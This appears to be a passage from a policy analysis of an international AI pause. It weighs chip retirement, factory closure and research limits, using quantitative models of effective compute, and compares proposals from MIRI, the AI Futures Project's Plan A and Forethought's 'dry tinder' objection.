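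The project would consider taxing consumer chips, or redesigning them so that they can't train AI, if production was on course to reach about twice its current level. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s. But algorithmic progress at g = 3 has the same effect as doubling the number of devices in less than eight months. After four years, the 5 to 10% would fall to 0.06 to 0.12% if the new methods worked as well on phones and laptops as on AI chips, which is doubtful because small devices have little memory and slow connections. Still, the retirement schedule can delay the date when consumer devices become sufficient, but only by slowing research.

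### Finding the gap and allowing for it

Hidden chips would show up as a difference between the number of chips factories made and the number inspectors could account for. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available, and require them to update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Without this rule, an owner could evade retirement by reporting a working chip as scrapped.

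Sales estimates are too imprecise to reveal hidden chips. A 5% error in the total is 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the 1.5% that might be hidden. Inspectors would need the factories' lists of serial numbers, and older chips may be impossible to trace fully.

Governments should count missing chips as running until they find them, and retire more of the others to compensate. At g = 6, the schedule allows 8.7 million H100-equivalents after one year. If 780,000 are missing, only 7.9 million known chips can remain. After two years the limit is 1.4 million, so only 660,000 known chips could remain. Four months later, the missing chips would use up the whole allowance. At that point, finding chips and stopping methods from leaking would do more good than retiring more chips.

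### Measuring progress without large training runs

Researchers normally estimate g by comparing models that companies have released. If a pause stops companies from training new frontier models, researchers will stop getting this evidence.

The draft agreement offers a partial replacement. Developers who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give an international technical body their code, their data and an estimate of the computation. The body could also obtain the finished model. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep officials at least somewhat up to date with any progress made despite the bans.

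However, the draft would allow these runs to use only methods on an approved list. Finding an unapproved method in a developer's code would be evidence of forbidden research, but finding none would be little evidence that the research had stopped, because developers who followed the rules would keep using the old methods. Auditors who checked only their runs could conclude that progress had stopped while researchers elsewhere continued to improve A.

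Officials could get a better measurement by running their own tests. Every three months, a small team would use the best methods it knew of to train models to the same score, and record how many FLOP this took. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could complete a 10²² FLOP run in about a week, so the team could repeat its largest test five times on them in a little over a month.

The team should test several sizes, such as 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, to see whether gains grow with size. Suppose a new method gives a 1.5-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the gain has risen by 10% with each tenfold increase in size. If the trend continued, the gain at 10²⁷ FLOP would be 2.4-fold. Extrapolating that far is risky, but a test at one size would not show the trend.

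These runs would still miss progress in post-training and in ways of using a finished model, such as better prompts. The team could measure post-training progress by starting from the same existing model each time and recording the computation needed to raise its score. Useful tests could fit under the draft agreement's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models. The draft's definition of restricted methods excludes better ways of using a finished model because they don't change its parameters. Officials could track these improvements by giving an unchanged model the same tasks and the same amount of computation each quarter.

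The tests also depend on the team knowing the best methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They propose using interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering to learn what these people are doing. A whistleblower might reveal that a new method exists without knowing how much it helps, and the team could then test it. The team would be doing algorithmic research, so it should publish its estimates of g but keep the methods secret. It should also change the test questions regularly so nobody can tune methods to them.

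### A rule for revising the rate

Quarterly measurements are too noisy to set the retirement rate on their own. Suppose each measured efficiency gain can be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. At g = 3, the true gain over three months is 1.32-fold, but the measured gain could be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.58, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.4 to 6.2. The same error in a measurement over a full year gives a range of only 2.5 to 3.6.

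Governments could therefore base the regular rate on the latest 12 months but still re-estimate g every three months, because they would need quarterly results to trigger an emergency cut. If they had planned for g = 6, they would expect a 1.57-fold gain in a quarter, and a 20% error could raise the measured gain to 1.88-fold. A trigger at 1.9-fold would rarely cause a false alarm. It would probably detect a true g of 20, which gives a 2.1-fold gain in a quarter, and would almost certainly detect a jump as large as the transformer's.

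It could miss a true g of 10, which gives only 1.78-fold. To catch this, governments would need a second trigger, such as a total gain since the start that is more than 20% above the plan. At a true g of 10, the total would be 29% above the plan after six months and 67% after a year, so measurement errors would be unlikely to hide the problem for long. Governments should also recalculate immediately if they discover a hidden stock of chips. They should speed up retirement as soon as either trigger is met, but slow it only after a full year of lower readings, because slowing it by mistake is harder to undo.

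Under the draft agreement, the Director-General, who heads its technical body, could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the limits on research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

The draft lets existing chips remain, so it sets no retirement rate, but governments could use the same procedure to set one. They would have to adapt it because destroying a chip, unlike changing a threshold, can't be reversed. During the 30 days, owners could move the extra chips into sealed storage that meets the strict test for retirement. Workers would destroy them only after the Council approved the cut.

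The veto is a bigger problem, because under the draft's procedure either country could end the emergency cut by refusing to approve it. If the planned g was 3 and the true value was 10, effective compute would rise by about 10% during a 30-day delay and by 83% during a six-month deadlock. A safer rule would keep the faster rate in force until both countries agreed on another.

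## Comparing retirement with other limits on the overhang

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year (g = 3), closing the chip factories reduces growth in effective compute over five years from about 29,000-fold to 243-fold. To stop the remaining growth, governments would have to retire chips, restrict research, or do both, in which case each measure could be milder. The most detailed plans for slowing AI differ on whether to control chips or research, and one of them would let the chip stock grow a thousandfold.

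### Five years of each policy

If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, effective compute at g = 3 grows 7.8-fold a year, or about 29,000-fold in five years. The table repeats this calculation for other policies. It uses g = 3 because MIRI's plan relies on that figure, and the last column uses the central estimate of g = 6. "Research limits" means laws that slow research to about 37% of its usual speed, which cuts g from 3 to 1.5, or from 6 to 1.9.

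| Policy | Effective compute after five years, g = 3 | Years of ordinary growth stored up, g = 3 | Effective compute after five years, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year | 29,000 times the start | 5.0 | 920,000 times the start |
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year, research limits | 900 | 3.3 | 3,200 |
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress stops completely | 119 | 2.3 | 119 |
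| Factories closed | 243 | 2.7 | 7,800 |
| Factories closed, 9% of chips fail each year | 150 | 2.4 | 4,900 |
| Factories closed, half of chips retired each year | 7.6 | 1.0 | 243 |
| Factories closed, research limits | 7.6 | 1.0 | 27 |
| Factories closed, research limits, 33% retired each year | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Factories closed, 67% retired each year | 1 | 0 | 32 |

The third column shows how many years of ordinary growth (7.8-fold a year) the increase represents. If the factories closed and the pause collapsed after five years, developers would have 2.7 years' worth of growth available at once. That is a dangerous jump, but they would still be 2.3 years behind where they would have been without a pause. If the factories had kept running, developers would have as much effective compute as if there had been no pause.

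These figures assume that research doesn't slow when the number of chips stops growing or falls. The earlier models suggest it would slow, perhaps by a lot, so the larger numbers in the table are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

### Why research limits and retirement work best together

Halving g has the same effect on effective compute as retiring half the chips each year, but it leaves more chips for people who use AI. At g = 3, governments that relied on retirement alone to hold effective compute flat would have about 214,000 H100-equivalents left after five years, from a base of 52 million. If research limits halved g to 1.5, they could hold effective compute flat and keep 6.8 million, or 32 times as many. In the first year they would retire 17 million instead of 35 million, sparing chips that cost roughly $230 billion.

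Using both retirement and research limits also protects against the failure of either. Suppose governments retire 33% of chips a year because they believe research limits have cut g to 1.5, but researchers ignore the limits and g is still 3. Effective compute then doubles every year and reaches 32 times its starting level after five years, compared with 243 times without retirement. If retirement stalls instead, research limits still hold growth to 1.5-fold a year.

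Slower research also makes hidden chips a less urgent problem. At g = 1.5, a hidden 1.5% of the base would take more than ten years to match the effective compute of the original base, compared with 3.8 years at g = 3. Legal limits also cover the small-scale research that retirement barely affects.

### Keeping the chips and restricting the research

Scher and colleagues, writing for MIRI, propose banning dangerous research and large training runs, putting inspectors in data centres, and leaving the chips running. The main attraction is that people would keep the AI services they have, since companies could keep running existing models. The research ban would also exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments could start with transparency measures and add restrictions as political support grew.

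They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they would do it anyway because limits on computation alone would leave developers free to keep advancing through better algorithms. A research ban is also the only measure in the table that could stop a new approach to AI that needed very few chips.

An open breach is harder to deal with than secret cheating, because inspectors may catch a government that cheats in secret but can't stop one that expels them and starts a training run. Other countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Sanctions usually take months or years to work, but a million H100s could finish a run a thousand times the proposed limit in about a month.

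Scher and colleagues acknowledge that decommissioning could give other countries a decade or more to respond, and that their compromise between political viability and effectiveness may not be the best one. They are optimistic that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. But that willingness might have to last for decades, because they would keep the halt in place until alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a years-long record of success.

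Their agreement also tracks new chips instead of ending production. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a violator could have 119 times as much effective compute after five years, even if the research ban worked perfectly. Production would probably grow more slowly once nobody could legally train large models, but the time available to respond would still shrink every year.

### Growing the chips and holding back the ideas

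The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, takes almost the opposite approach. Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An international consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use, while the United States and China kept building data centres open to each other's inspectors.

Computing power would grow about fivefold a year until the end of 2033 and then perhaps 1.6-fold a year. Over the first five years, it would grow about a thousandfold, more than four times as much as effective compute would grow if the factories closed and research were left unrestricted, with g = 3. But some of that growth would not be overhang, because both countries would let developers build more capable models under a ceiling that rose at the same rate for everyone. Developers would already be using some of the extra computing power for models that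 others had inspected and tested.

The AI Futures Project prefers this because governments can guard a data centre full of chips much more easily than they can stop a secret project from copying a better algorithm. Extra computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as using a very large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

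The plan also depends on getting useful work out of AI during the slowdown. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and then have billions of copies work on alignment and other problems. Even on this slow path, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

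If a pause achieves nothing, there might not be another one. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the New START nuclear arms treaty lapsed in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of Plan A's authors estimates about a 50% chance that an international AI slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. On this view, governments should use the time to make AI safe as quickly as they can instead of trying to stop all AI progress.

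If the deal broke down, Plan A would rely on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same arrangement. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to its share before the deal. In effect, Plan A would retire chips all at once in an emergency instead of on a schedule.

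### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson thinks this could make a failed deal much more dangerous than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material that people pile up while trying to control a fire. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

In Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (600 times faster).

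The exact speeds are doubtful. Under the project's older working estimate, ten times more experiment compute yields only 2.5 times the research effort, and the same process would take about two months in 2033 and nine days in 2040. The higher estimate of research effort could still be right, because extra chips would also run more copies of the AI researchers. But even two months would leave governments very little time to react.

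Algorithms would build up along with chips. Plan A requires developers to publish their algorithms, including those the consortium bans, so anyone who broke the deal could start using the banned ones almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion on their own.

Forethought gives reasons to doubt that governments would destroy the data centres in time. Governments might take days to detect a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its models and methods to a safe place. The violator could also prepare by disabling the shutdown mechanisms and sending troops to defend its sites.

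The third problem is that countries might choose not to enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works if fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking. The same fear could stop a country from enforcing the deal, because if China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-built industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By then, these could make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests that governments could hand the decision to reliable AI systems, which would attack without waiting for a human order. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy.

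How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to end in disaster, making it faster does little extra harm. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

Davidson would therefore freeze the hardware and let software improve slowly. If software improved at the rate in the research-limits row, effective compute would grow 7.6-fold in five years. Davidson accepts that this has two serious drawbacks. Developers would have to rely more on efficient models whose reasoning may be hard to read, and better software could leak to secret projects. Developers could reduce the risk from leaks by improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware.

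The best argument for starting with a freeze is that governments can reverse it. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, they could reopen the factories. If they instead built data centres first and then found that they couldn't destroy them reliably, they would have to persuade owners to give up very valuable property. Davidson is unsure which route is safer overall and is sympathetic to much of Plan A. The AI Futures Project also takes the objection seriously, and its *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) says that a version limiting mainly compute would address the concern and be easier to enforce.

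### Dismantling the chips and the factories

A freeze still leaves 52 million H100-equivalents in place. In the online discussion of Plan A, one commenter proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and disperse the engineers who build them. The commenter estimated that anyone who later broke the agreement would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again.

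Destroying the factories matters more for this delay than destroying the chips. If governments retired every chip but kept the factories, manufacturers could replace the whole stock in about 20 months at the 2026 rate once production was running again. Keeping the factories would make the policy easier to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake, but it would also make it easier for a country to break out of the pause.

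The commenter mainly argues that governments are much better at controlling physical objects than research. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a new training dataset that makes AI slightly more capable in ways the usual tests miss. American regulators have 200 staff and are also dealing with biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they understand the problem, other companies have copied the method. The commenter doubts that regulating research could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

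Halving the speed of research would cut g from 3 to 1.7. With the factories closed, effective compute would then grow 16-fold in five years, and governments would have to retire 42% of the chips each year to keep it from growing. An outright ban like MIRI's might work better than the case-by-case approvals in this example, since officials would not have to judge whether each new method was safe. But they would still have to find out who was doing the research.

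One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little strategically in a world full of data centres, but it might have the largest computing cluster on Earth if everyone else had given up their chips. By 2040 the project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient, while other countries were still negotiating how to restart.

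The commenter thinks spies would probably find such a project, and that countries willing to destroy their own factories would also be willing to bomb it. A hidden project that built a powerful AI would still need robots, factories and more chips to gain much power from it, which other countries would notice. The commenter also expects most of the hidden chips to break after about five years, but this is less convincing because evidence on older chips suggests many would last longer.

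### How far developers would catch up

Whether any of these drawbacks is worth accepting depends partly on what developers would do when a pause ended. At one extreme, they would immediately use all the chips and methods that had accumulated. At the other, they would resume from where they stopped, at the old rate, so a five-year pause would delay all later progress by five years.

Developers probably couldn't take full advantage of the overhang as soon as a pause ended. They learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if they had already done one of 10²⁷. They would also have to rebuild teams and fix problems that appear only at large scale. But they could still catch up quickly. If OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026 came from two years of unused research and computing power, a developer can work through a backlog that large within months.

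There are few clear examples of other technologies catching up rapidly after an outside interruption. The closest may be the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend before progress stalled again.

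Naval building is a more ambiguous case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped the construction of new battleships, and the great powers built warships quickly after the limits lapsed in 1936. The approach of war explains that rush at least as well as any unused capacity does.

In other cases, the restrictions never fully ended. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in 1974 and agreed to replace the halt with strict guidelines the following year. Safety rules made nuclear reactors much more expensive after the 1960s. People who want lighter rules hope costs might fall tenfold, but they don't hope for a sudden drop to where the old trend would have put costs by now.

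This pattern makes sense because governments rarely lift a ban all at once, and investors and students move to other fields while it lasts. Suppliers also slow down when they lose their main customer, as many AI chipmakers would.

These reasons apply best to a long pause that closes factories and discourages research. If a pause banned only the largest training runs, companies would keep selling AI services, hiring researchers and buying chips, so they would be ready to scale up when the pause ended. An agreement that collapses because one side cheats is also likely to end much faster than a law that a parliament repeals. The precedents therefore suggest that a complete and immediate catch-up is less likely, but they are weak evidence about a treaty that breaks down while the chips are still running.

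### Whether a slower build-up is worth having

A policy can be useful even if it doesn't hold effective compute flat. Suppose dangerous capabilities need 1,000 times the effective compute that exists on the first day of the pause. Nobody knows the real figure, but this assumption lets us estimate how many years each policy would add.

| Policy | Years to 1,000-fold growth, g = 3 | Years to 1,000-fold growth, g = 6 |
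|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.6-fold a year | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Factories closed | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Factories closed, half of chips retired each year | 17 | 6.3 |
| Factories closed, research limits | 17 | 10 |

At g = 3, closing the factories adds about three years, and retiring half the chips every year adds another eleven. Those years could help a lot if researchers and governments used them well. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, though they doubt it would be long enough.

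The opposing argument is that a year of delay is more useful at some stages than at others. Safety researchers probably learn most from systems close to the dangerous level, so a long wait with much weaker models might teach them little that still applies later. A pause could also use up the political support that governments would need for a second one. If it ended abruptly, developers could race through the most important stage with no time to study it.

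If a pause has a 50% chance of breaking down over ten years, with the same risk every year, it has about a 29% chance of breaking down within the first five, which is high enough to matter. Retiring chips would reduce the damage from an abrupt end. At g = 3, if governments had retired half the chips each year, developers would have about one year's ordinary growth available after five years, instead of the 2.7 years' worth available if governments had only closed the factories.

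Governments that wanted to delay a dangerous level of effective compute by a fixed time could also retire fewer chips than they would need to stop growth. If that level was 1,000 times the starting point, a ten-year delay would require retiring about a third of the remaining chips each year at g = 3, or two-thirds at g = 6, compared with 67% and 83% to hold effective compute flat. If it was only 100 times the starting point, the same delay would require 47% and 74%. Governments would probably not know which level was dangerous until somebody had built a dangerous system.
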